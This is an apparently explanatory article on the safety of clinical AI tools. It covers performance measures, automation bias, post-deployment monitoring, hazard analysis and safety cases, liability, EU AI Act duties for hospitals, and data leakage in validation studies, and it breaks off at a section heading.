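# Medical AI Safety: The Main Challenges and the Solutions Proposed for Clinical Deployment

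## Clinical AI tools, how they can harm patients, and what the reviews found

Medical AI safety is the effort to keep machine-learning software from harming the patients whose care it influences. This software learns patterns from past data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A clinical AI tool is machine-learning software whose makers intend its output to influence care, for example by warning that a patient is getting worse, marking a suspicious spot on a scan, drafting a note or suggesting a treatment. Developers are responsible for how they build and describe the tool. Much of the remaining work falls to the hospital or clinic that adopts it, which has to decide what the tool is for, whether it works on local patients, who checks its output and when to switch it off.

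### The main kinds of tool

Risk-prediction tools estimate the chance of a future event from data the hospital already collects. One such tool predicts cardiac arrest on general wards, so that staff can look at the patient before the heart stops. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (2026) is the protocol for a trial of this tool in four hospitals.

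Image-reading tools find or classify abnormalities in pictures. In colonoscopy, the tool marks a suspected growth on the live video while the doctor is still looking at that stretch of bowel. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) counts these systems among the successes and credits the timing of the mark, which appears as the doctor is making a decision.

Language models are trained to produce text, and assistants built on them summarise records, draft notes and answer questions. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines one such assistant in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. When a clinician pressed a button in the electronic record, the software sent the de-identified notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and showed its comments on diagnosis, tests and treatment in a text box. Staff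 used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024.

The newest tools, often called agents, chain several steps together. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (2026) describes SAFE–AI, which searches patient charts for overdoses and late medication. A language model extracts the relevant facts from the free text, and fixed clinical rules then determine whether they indicate an error. Agents have the most limited clinical record of the four kinds of tool. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (2026) covers more than 200 studies and found that relatively few of the systems had reached a real clinical setting.

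### The basic measures of performance

A few measures describe how often a tool is right when it gives yes-or-no answers. Suppose 50 patients in a hypothetical group of 1,000 will deteriorate, and the tool flags 135 of the group.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Even with these respectable figures, the nurse who answers the alerts gets 95 false alarms and 40 real ones. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have, or go on to develop, the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. PPV falls when the condition is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000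 patients were going to deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 real alerts out of 107, a PPV of about 7%.

All three figures depend on the score at which the hospital chooses to raise a flag, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented patients form 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.90 means the patient who will deteriorate has the higher score in 42,750 of them.

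Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated tool predicts a 20% risk of deterioration for each of 200 patients, about 40 of them will deteriorate. The AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If all of this tool's predicted risks were halved, its AUROC would not change, but a doctor who acts at a predicted risk of 10% would miss patients whose true risk is 15%.

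### From an output to a harmed patient

None of these measures covers what happens once the output reaches a person. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) trace how a weakness in a tool can lead to patient injury in five stages. The weakness is in the data, the design or the software version. It causes a wrong, missing or overconfident output. A clinician then accepts the output, questions it or never sees it. That response changes a test, prescription, referral or discharge, and the change may injure the patient.

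An error can stop at any of these points. A doctor may dismiss a false flag in seconds, or it may lead to a scan and a biopsy. Correct outputs can also do harm if a tool finds more true cases than the specialists can see, because everyone on the list then waits longer.

The Kenyan study is one of the few to track an assistant's errors through to clinicians' actions and patient outcomes. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which staff had used the assistant. Fifty of GPT-4o's responses contained a hallucination, a statement that the source record or the facts do not support. For instance, the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". The panel judged 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, most often because they recommended an unsuitable drug. Clinicians appeared to have followed the potentially harmful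 advice fully in 25 of those cases, partly in 42, and not at all in 48. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result. In 118 consultations, the assistant's advice removed or reduced a risk already present in the clinician's first notes.

So more than half of the harmful advice got past the person who was supposed to catch it. But the panel worked from written notes and could not distinguish clinicians who followed the assistant's advice from those who would have prescribed the same drug anyway.

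Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or to rely on the absence of one, despite evidence against it. Relying on the absence of a suggestion gets less attention. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) illustrates it with a thought experiment about a chest X-ray tool that finds 95% of lung nodules. When the tool flags a spot, hospital rules require the radiologist to record an independent opinion. When the tool misses a nodule and returns "no findings", no such rule applies, and the radiologist looks a little less carefully and misses it too. The file later records the miss as the radiologist's oversight and doesn't mention the software.

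Karraz and Shahin call this "AI omission trust" and argue that safeguards against automation bias cannot prevent it because there is no suggestion to resist. That seems too strong. A radiologist who reads every film before seeing any AI output has a defence against missed findings as well as false flags, though this takes more work. Karraz and Shahin also say that nobody has yet measured the effect. Still, the mechanism is believable, and it explains why a hospital could have this problem without knowing it.

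The number of steps between a tool's output and the patient's treatment also matters. Xu and colleagues observe that the tools with demonstrated benefit led directly to one simple action. For example, an anaesthetist who is warned of falling blood pressure during surgery can treat it immediately. A sepsis warning must pass through several people, each of whom may doubt it or be busy, and trials of sepsis tools have had correspondingly mixed results.

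### What each type of review can show

Hospital teams rely on reviews because they cannot read all the primary studies. In a systematic review, researchers define one specific question, search for every study that bears on it, and appraise each study by criteria set in advance. If the studies are similar enough, the researchers can pool the results into a single estimate, which is called meta-analysis. A systematic review is the kind of review that can show whether a type of tool lowers mortality, provided that the trials exist.

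Xu and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied, the methods they used and the gaps that remain, usually without grading the quality of each study or estimating an effect. They charted 275 of 43,394 records and identified five recurring barriers to clinical value: limited validation, poor fit with clinical work, fragmented data systems, little evidence on equity, and uncertain economics and governance. Only 13 of the 275 records (4.7%) reported a measure of how the tool affected work, such as how often staff overrode it, and only 20 (7.3%) reported results by patient group.

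Those percentages are less stark than they look, because they reflect how often authors gave workflow and equity prominence rather than how often anyone measured them. The charting relied mainly on titles and abstracts, which often omit such details. In addition, a program applying keyword rules removed most of the records before any person read them, and 169 of the 275 records were themselves reviews.

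A review of reviews synthesizes published reviews. It can show what a field agrees on and what it neglects, but its evidence is two steps removed from patients. Conceptual papers, such as those by Karraz and Shahin and by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, build an argument from sources chosen for that purpose. They are useful for identifying a mechanism but not for estimating how often it operates.

### The 2026 review of reviews

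*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent synthesis. It covers 25 reviews of what happens to clinical AI tools after development, found by searching MEDLINE, Embase, Scopus and Web of Science from their beginnings to 28 February 2026. Two reviewers screened each record independently. The team coded the findings line by line and grouped them into three themes.

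The first theme is that a tool's safety depends not only on its algorithm but also on who the patients are, how the output fits into the working day, and whether staff have the time and standing to disagree with it. El Arab and colleagues are wary of assuming that a tool is safe because people can check, override or stop it. They want hospitals to design, test and audit this human oversight.

The second theme is that nearly all reviewers urge hospitals to keep monitoring a tool after it goes live, but few sources report anyone doing so. A 2024 review of 39 sources on the subject found only nine that described a method tried in a clinic. Monitoring is needed because a tool's performance can decline when the data it receives in use differ from the data its developers built it on, a problem known as distribution shift, or drift when it develops over time. A 2021 systematic review cited by El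 Arab and colleagues found that calibration deteriorated more often than the ability to rank patients. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC, which measures ranking, could therefore miss the more common problem.

The third theme is that governance has to last as long as the tool does, from local validation (testing on the site's own patients and data) through updates and incident reports to retirement. Published implementation frameworks cover planning in much more detail than what to do after launch.

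El Arab and colleagues describe this as a gap between recommendations and practice. They distinguish three levels of evidence, which are principles and guidance, tests close to care, and long-term records from tools in actual use. The tests include silent trials, in which a tool runs on live data while clinicians cannot see its output. Only the long-term records can support a claim of lasting safety, and the review found the least evidence at that level. It does not claim that monitoring is absent, and it may have missed some, because its search covered English-language journal articles and a hospital that checks its sepsis alerts every month has little reason to write a paper about it.

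They also warn against counting 25 reviews that all call for human oversight as 25 separate findings, because reviewers draw on the same studies and cite the same influential frameworks. Papers outside their sample overlap in the same way. El Arab and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin all cite the poor results of the same widely used commercial sepsis model in external validation, that is, on data from patients its developers had not used. Someone who reads all three papers may think that three different models failed.

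El Arab and colleagues did not calculate the overlap between their sources, because many were policy documents and frameworks with no list of studies to compare. They judged qualitatively that the findings on monitoring, silent trials and drift rest on partly separate evidence, while those on governance, fairness and human oversight rest more on repeated citation. This is a reason to trust the finding that tools drift more than the finding that committees help.

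### Why benefits are easier to find than harms

Karraz and Shahin argue that the literature is skewed towards positive findings. In their reading, studies that report safety benefits tend to be rigorous, while studies of risks are weaker and get less attention, partly because a missed diagnosis or a slow loss of skill is hard to measure and therefore hard to publish.

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of trials in which patients, clinicians or members of the public used generative AI, almost always a language model. Only 27 reports fully described the tool's errors and how the researchers had looked for them, and only 17 fully reported which version of the model they had tested. The standard was strict, since meeting most of the requirements did not count as full reporting. *AI-Based Clinical Decision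 Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026), a systematic review, found that only two of 11 studies had planned any structured monitoring of adverse events and that none recorded whether clinicians agreed with the tool or overrode it. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), a scoping review of pharmacy practice, describes a large gap in research on specific risks to patients.

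Medical research was under-reporting harms long before AI, however. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, cites a review of 133 trial reports from 2006 and 2007, 27% of which gave no information on severe adverse events. Researchers do report unsafe output from language models. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (2026), a systematic review, records safety concerns in 28 of 31 studies and unsafe recommendations in 10. The claim is therefore more accurate if limited to injuries to patients, which the literature documents poorly, because it documents dangerous outputs fairly well.

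*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 9,691 patients that followed the Kenyan study and ran between April and July 2025. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Independent reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the tool. The trial was too small to detect a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions, which would take more than 100,000 patients by the paper's estimate.

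Harm caused by a tool can also be hard to attribute to it. The protocol for the cardiac arrest trial states that adverse events will probably reflect the patients' underlying illness. That is a fair expectation on a general ward, but if staff checked a patient less often because the tool had given no alert, and the patient then had an arrest, that would look like underlying illness too. The four hospitals could still catch such a case, because doctors at their regular meetings on deaths and cardiac arrests can report a suspicion to the trial's safety board.

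### The recurring challenges and the proposed safeguards

Most of these problems are older than language models. *Safety challenges of AI in medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), written when GPT-4 and o1 were current, already distinguished faults specific to language models, mainly invented answers, from faults that any clinical AI tool can have, such as poor calibration and bias. The same eight challenges recur in the 2026 reviews. The table pairs each challenge with a remedy from El Arab and colleagues, Sebin and Karaman Sebin, or the brief *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* from NSW Health, the health service of New South Wales.

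| Challenge | How it can reach the patient | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Weak validation | The tool did well on old records from one hospital and does worse at the next | External validation, then local validation and a silent trial before launch |
| Distribution shift | Patients, scanners or coding change, and predicted risks drift away from real ones | Regular checks of calibration as well as AUROC; updates under rules set in advance |
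| Unequal performance | A good average hides frequent errors in one group | Results by patient group before and after launch; scrutiny of what the tool learned to predict |
| False text | A note or answer contains a hallucination and a clinician acts on it | Answers tied to vetted sources; checks against the record; a tool that can decline to answer |
| Automation bias | A clinician follows a wrong suggestion or relaxes when the tool is silent | Tests of staff with deliberately wrong advice; time and authority to override |
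| Alert fatigue | After many false or unhelpful alerts, staff pay less attention to the real one | Fewer alerts, each with a clear action; records of overrides and workload |
| Missing monitoring | Performance falls and nobody notices | Measures, review dates and limits for action, fixed before launch |
| Unclear responsibility | Someone notices a fault and nobody has the power to act | A named owner for each step, with authority to restrict or withdraw the tool |

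Most entries in the right-hand column are reasonable ideas that have yet to be proven. NSW Health describes many of the solutions in its own brief as "theoretical, advocated by subject matter experts or policy-driven", rather than tested in a working health system. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also present their controls as proposals for testing, and note that there is still limited evidence that governance reduces harm to patients.

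The safeguards also conflict with each other. Suppose the hospital with the 1,000 hypothetical patients tries to reduce alert fatigue by raising the score needed for a flag, so that sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 98%. Staff now answer 49 alerts instead of 135, and 30 of the 49 are correct. But the tool now misses 20 deteriorating patients instead of 10.

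## Stating the intended use, the hazards and who is responsible

The tool's intended use determines whether 49 alerts with 20 missed patients is better than 135 alerts with 10 missed patients. If nurses still check every patient, the tool only adds to their checks, and fewer alerts are probably better. If the tool replaces those checks, nobody else will be looking for the 20 patients it misses. The team therefore has to write down the intended use before it can judge any of the tool's performance figures.

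### Writing the intended-use statement

An intended-use statement sets out what a tool does, for which patients, who uses it and where. Take a hypothetical hospital that wants software to sort chest X-rays by urgency. The brochure describes the product as "helping radiologists to prioritise chest X-rays". The hospital might write this instead:

> The tool moves chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologists' reading list for adults in the emergency department. A radiologist still reads every film, and nobody uses the tool's output to make a diagnosis or send a patient home.

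The brochure's version is too vague to test. Suppose the hospital collects 100 urgent films, 60 showing a collapsed lung and 40 showing pneumonia, and the tool flags 57 of the collapsed lungs and 20 of the pneumonias. If "urgent" means only a collapsed lung, the tool's sensitivity is 95%. If it includes pneumonia, the sensitivity is 77%. Because the brochure doesn't define "urgent", the developer can quote 95% in good faith to a hospital that counts both conditions, where the tool will miss nearly a quarter of the urgent films. The tool also can't fail a test conclusively, because someone can always blame a bad result on the choice of films.

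The EU's AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its amended form, also defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The developer sets that purpose in its instructions for use, sales materials and statements, so a team would do well to keep the sales slides. The hospital's own statement of intended use can be narrower than the developer's, but if it is broader, the developer's evidence doesn't cover the extra uses.

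The statement should also give a reason for using the tool at all. *Advancing Healthcare AI Governance* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 22 published frameworks for governing AI in healthcare, and a recurring recommendation is to study current care before choosing a tool. For the X-ray tool, that means finding out how long a film showing a collapsed lung now waits to be read. If radiologists already read every emergency film within 20 minutes, changing the order can't achieve much.

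### Going through a hazard analysis

A hazard analysis lists the ways a tool could harm patients in its intended use, with a rating for each and a decision about what to do. The people who write it should include some who will work with the tool, because they know how the work is done on a busy night.

They begin by following one film from the scanner to the patient's treatment and asking at each point what could go wrong. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) groups risks by source, which helps show when a list contains only software faults. The system might invent an irregular heartbeat when it summarises a patient's history. A surgeon using it might notice only the outputs that agree with a diagnosis already made. The institution might let each department buy its own tools, so that nobody sees the combined risk.

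The list should also cover whatever the tool replaces. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello describes a hypothetical hospital whose software scans patients' records every 15 minutes for early signs of sepsis. Before the software arrived, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift. If the nurses stop screening, the hospital loses a check that did not depend on the software.

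The team then writes down the cause of each failure and its consequence for the patient. The cause determines the remedy. A film can go unflagged because the collapse is faint, the department has a new scanner or the network is down, and a better algorithm would help with only some of these.

The next step is to rate the risk, which combines the severity of the harm with the likelihood that the harm, rather than just the malfunction, will occur. Suppose the department takes 200 films a day, four of them show a collapsed lung, and the tool misses one in 20 of those four, or about 73 a year. If one in 25 of the patients whose films are missed suffers a serious injury because of the delay, the hospital should expect about three injuries a year. The one in 25 is a guess by senior doctors, and the record should label it as a guess. Some of these patients would have waited too long even without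 the tool, but the tool can lengthen their wait because every flagged film now goes ahead of theirs.

For each risk that is too high, the team chooses a control. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks designing the hazard out first, protective measures such as alarms second, and warnings and training for any remaining risk last. The team then rates the risk again with the control in place and records who accepts the remaining risk, which must be someone with the authority to refuse it.

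Here is how part of the analysis might look for the X-ray tool. Severity (S) runs from 1 (no injury) to 5 (death), with 4 meaning permanent or life-threatening injury. Likelihood (L) is 1 for less than once in ten years, 2 for once every few years, 3 for about once a year, 4 for several times a year, and 5 for every month or more.

| Failure and cause | Consequence | Before | Control | After | Who accepts the remaining risk |
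|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a collapsed lung because the finding is faint | The film waits behind flagged ones and treatment comes late | S4, L4 | No film waits more than an hour; the treating doctor can phone to move one up | S4, L2 | Medical director |
| The tool flags harmless films because skin folds resemble a collapsed lung | Real cases wait among the false ones | S3, L4 | The hospital sets the score for a flag using its own films | S3, L2 | Head of radiology |
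| The network fails at night and films arrive without a score | Staff take the missing flag to mean "not urgent" | S4, L3 | The screen shows "not scored" and the list returns to order of arrival | S4, L1 | Medical director |
| An emergency doctor takes "no flag" to mean "normal" | A patient with a collapsed lung goes home | S5, L3 | Only radiologists can see the flags | S5, L1 | Medical director |
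| A child's film reaches a tool built on adults | The film gets an unreliable place in the list | S3, L2 | The system filters films by age first | S3, L1 | Head of radiology |

The emergency doctor's mistake is what the AI Act calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Hiding the flags removes the opportunity for this mistake. Training doctors not to rely on them would have been cheaper but less effective.

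Many teams multiply the two ratings into a single score, which loses information because a score of 5 can mean a death less than once in ten years or a harmless nuisance every month. Controls can also create hazards. The one-hour limit works only if there are enough radiologists, and on a busy evening it could push old, harmless films ahead of a newly flagged one. All the "after" ratings are predictions until the hospital has timed the queue. The team should reopen the analysis when the software version, the scanners or the users change.

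Hazards are harder to list for language models. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that these models' mistakes can be confident and less regular than human ones, and they advise institutions to examine what kinds of errors a system makes as well as how often. Since a team can't list every false sentence a model might write, it can list those that would do the most damage, such as a wrong allergy or dose, and build its controls around them.

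### Safety cases and the standards for clinical software

A hazard analysis says what could go wrong. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a tool is nevertheless safe enough for a stated use. It starts from one claim, breaks it into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the X-ray tool, the main claim might be that patients come to no more harm from delay than they did when radiologists read films in order of arrival. That would rest on at least three further claims:

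- The tool flags at least 95% of collapsed lungs on this hospital's own films. The evidence would be a local validation.
- No film waits more than an hour. The evidence would be records of the queue from a silent trial.
- Staff can tell "not scored" from "not urgent". The evidence would be a test with the radiologists who work nights.

Laying the argument out like this shows where it is weak. For example, if nobody has tested the screen on night staff, the hospital can see the gap and either run the test or decide to proceed without it.

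The standard ISO 14971 sets out how manufacturers should analyse, control and review risks, but leaves each manufacturer to set its own criteria for an acceptable risk. A companion guide, BS/AAMI 34971, applies it to machine learning. In England, the NHS has separate standards for the manufacturer of health software (DCB0129) and the organisation that puts it into use (DCB0160). Both require a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician with training in risk management. The two organisations each have to assess hazards because each has information the other lacks, such as the manufacturer's knowledge of the training data and the hospital's knowledge of how many radiologists work at night.

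However, a safety case can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, partly because the people involved assumed its long record meant it was safe. A hospital that has already signed a contract for an AI system may be tempted to assume the system is safe too. It helps to have someone who did not write the safety case look for flaws in it, and to state in advance which findings would overturn its main claim.

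### What reviews of governance frameworks found

Governance frameworks set out the committees, checks and records an organisation needs across all its AI tools. Hussein and colleagues searched 26 journals in PubMed for articles from 2019 to 2024, read 137 articles and identified 22 frameworks. They sorted the recommendations into seven domains and tabulated 18 of the frameworks.

| Domain | Frameworks covering it (of 18) |
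|---|---|
| Developing and training the model | 10 |
| Defining the problem | 9 |
| Deployment and integration | 8 |
| Monitoring and maintenance | 8 |
| Evaluating the model for local patients | 7 |
| Organisational structure | 6 |
| Evaluating and selecting external products | 4 |

The best-covered domain is building a model and the least covered is judging a product from outside, although a hospital that buys its tools never builds a model and has to judge a product every time. Khan and colleagues reviewed 25 frameworks and found a different gap, with 84% covering planning but only 24% covering improvement after deployment. Hussein and colleagues found monitoring covered almost as often as problem definition, probably because it is easier to recommend monitoring a tool than to explain how to improve it.

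The frameworks agree on a good deal. Hussein and colleagues collected the recommendations that at least two articles shared, including a committee with clinical, technical, legal and patient members, a way for staff to report errors and a way to stop a tool that goes badly wrong. Agreement is not evidence of benefit, but Duke University's health system had at least used its own framework extensively, governing 52 models with it by the time it published the details.

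The main objection is that most frameworks are designed for large academic hospitals like Duke, with data scientists, statisticians and informatics staff that a rural clinic doesn't have. Hussein and colleagues respond with HAIRA, a five-level scale with benchmarks in each domain, which runs from small practices at level 1 to leading academic centres at level 5.

A graded scale is easier for small organisations to meet, but it grades them by their resources, while the danger to a patient depends on the tool. A two-doctor clinic needs little governance for appointment-scheduling software and a lot for software that suggests drug doses. If the clinic can't carry out the controls a tool needs, it should narrow the intended use or not adopt the tool. Organisations can share some of the work. For example, a regional hospital could write a single hazard analysis for all the clinics that use the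 same product and leave each clinic to fill in the rows about its own staff and network.

The objection is stronger for poor hospitals. If a hospital has no radiologist, the alternative to an imperfect X-ray tool may be waiting a week for someone competent to read the film. The safety case should then compare the tool with that delay, and a tool that would be unacceptable in a well-staffed department could pass.

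### Who is liable when a tool harms a patient

Naming an owner for each risk settles who should act inside the hospital, but law and contracts determine who pays after an injury. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that malpractice liability depends on whether a clinician met the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would have done. AI makes this standard hard to apply, because a surgeon might be negligent for following a bad recommendation or for ignoring a good one. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) raises the possibility that using AI will itself become part of the standard. Developers may be liable for defective design or for failing to warn of a danger, and hospitals for careless implementation or oversight.

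The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published an issue brief on the division of responsibility for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against a tool harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

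Two weeks later the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA holds that a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires the use of a particular product should be responsible for the resulting errors.

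The AMA represents the doctors it wants to protect, and one can object that a doctor with no liability has less reason to check the output. How much these concerns matter depends on the tool. A doctor can read a suggested prescription and reject it. With the X-ray tool, no radiologist decides to leave the missed film at the bottom of the list, and the delay has already happened by the time one opens it. For tools like this, the AMA's argument seems right to me, or at least much stronger than it is for prescriptions.

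Contracts often shift responsibility from vendors to physicians. Silvertooth (2026), in *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor*, warns fellow physicians that vendors have already assigned responsibilities to them in agreements they probably clicked through. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death lawsuit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

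In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. If the hospital gives that promise, it may have to pay for a fault in the vendor's software. Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's brief targets these clauses. A hospital can ask the vendor to indemnify it instead, but in *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expects vendors to resist broad promises. The firm advises that the clause expressly cover claims of algorithmic bias.

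Monitoring is the duty most likely to go unassigned. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, arguing that outsiders can't easily find flaws in an opaque system. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. A hospital can protect itself by checking, before it signs, that the contract names a party responsible for each control in its hazard analysis.

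### Hospitals' duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and supply it under their own name, from deployers, who use it under their own authority. A hospital that buys a tool is a deployer, but if it builds a tool and puts it into service under its own name, it is also a provider.

Most of the duties attach to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the 2026 amendments left AI-enabled medical devices within that class. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, set out what this means for a hospital. It must:

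- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- ensure that the input data are representative;
- monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents;
- assess the effect on fundamental rights, where the Act requires it;
- explain the system's role in a decision to an affected patient who asks.

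Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In an EU-commissioned survey that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations.

Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the deadline for meeting the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but an amending regulation postponed it in July 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products covered by EU safety legislation. Medical devices generally belong to the later group. Software that sorts emergency patients may fall under the earlier date, because the Act lists emergency triage among its stand-alone uses, so a hospital should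 ask the developer which date applies. The EU's separate law on medical devices applies in the meantime.

Device makers wanted a single route through device law, not just a delay. Their association, MedTech Europe, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption while medical technology did not. Under the amended Act, the European Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, and it may limit the matching AI Act requirements there. This power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it does not extend to the hospital's main duties, which are in Article 26.

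## Judging the published evidence for a tool

When a hospital asks how well a tool works, the developer usually cites a validation study, in which researchers run the finished model on patients whose outcomes they already know and count how often it was right. Most of these studies are retrospective, meaning they use records of completed care. The value of the result as evidence depends a good deal on where the patients came from.

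*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a guide to appraising prediction models, distinguishes three kinds of test. Apparent performance is a model's score on the same data its developers used to build it, which it can achieve partly by memorising those data. Internal validation splits or resamples the developers' own dataset. External validation uses data from other patients. The word "validation" can mislead, because computer scientists often use "validation data" for the data with which they tune a model. A paper's "validation accuracy" may therefore come from patients whose data were used to tune the model.

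### The COVID-19 models

During the pandemic, researchers published COVID-19 prediction models by the hundred. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, kept a running systematic review of them. The final version, from 2022, searched the literature up to February 2021 and appraised 606 prognostic models, which predict who will fall ill or how an illness will develop. (A model counts again each time a new study tested it.)

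The reviewers rated 545 of the 606 models (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. A high rating means that the methods could easily have produced a wrong performance figure, usually one that is too favorable, but it doesn't prove that they did. The most common causes were samples that were too small (408 models) and unsuitable or incomplete measures of performance (338).

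In the studies at low risk of bias, AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 for newly developed models and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external validations. This gap is a reason to distrust a developer's first figure, although it doesn't measure a drop in performance because the two ranges don't cover all the same models. Five models performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. For 262 of the 381 new models, the developers did not publish the underlying equation, which made the models harder for others to check.

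### How data leakage inflates accuracy

Data leakage occurs when a model's training or test data contains information the model would not have when used. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) measured the effect of leakage by building the same models with and without it. The models were designed to recognise schizophrenia from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. One dataset held 12-minute recordings from 28 people, half of them with schizophrenia. Researchers usually cut such recordings into short pieces to get more examples, and ten-second pieces give 72 per person, or 2,016 in all.

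Suppose a researcher shuffles the 2,016 pieces and sets a tenth aside for testing. About 65 of each person's pieces end up in the training data and about seven in the test data. Everyone's EEG has quirks unrelated to schizophrenia, so the model can learn to recognise the 28 people and repeat each person's diagnosis from the training data. Suppose it does this correctly for 93% of the test pieces. For the other 7%, it has to rely on signs of the illness and is right 65% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 93% + (7% × 65%), or about 97.6%.

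The model is right 65% of the time for new patients at a clinic, whose data it was not trained on, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The 93% is invented, but the two totals are close to what Racz and Csukly found. On these recordings, a model made of many decision trees scored 97.5% when pieces from one person could appear in both the training and test sets, and 64.7% when each person's data stayed in one set. REVE, a recent model pretrained on a large collection of EEG recordings, fell from 98.3% to 73.1%.

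Leakage can also occur before the data are split into training and test sets. Suppose researchers have 1,000 measurements per patient, all unrelated to the disease. About 50 will differ between sick and healthy patients by chance at the usual 5% significance level. If the researchers pick those 50 using all their patients and only then set some aside for testing, the chance differences will also appear in the test patients, and a useless model will seem to work. This mistake added 7 to 10 percentage points to measured accuracy in one of Racz and Csukly's experiments and made almost no difference in another.

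A model's inputs can reveal the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a model meant to warn of pneumonia will look excellent if its data include antibiotic prescriptions, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection.

Racz and Csukly found leakage from the splitting error, the selection error or both in 61 of 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from EEG. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% in papers with leakage and 86% in those without. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 studies and describes one in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% once the researchers split the data by patient. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a 2026 review, reports that 25 studies (62.5%) selected measurements or filled in missing values before splitting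 the data.

Other fields look better. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, also from 2026, rates 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage, although the reviewers could judge only by the reported methods. Young and colleagues report that high-risk methods fell from 66.7% of studies in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the earlier period contained only three studies.

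In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) warn that a meta-analysis inherits the leakage in the studies it combines. A hospital can ask the developer whether any patient contributed to both the training and the test data, and what the developer did to the data before splitting them.

### Test patients who make the task too easy

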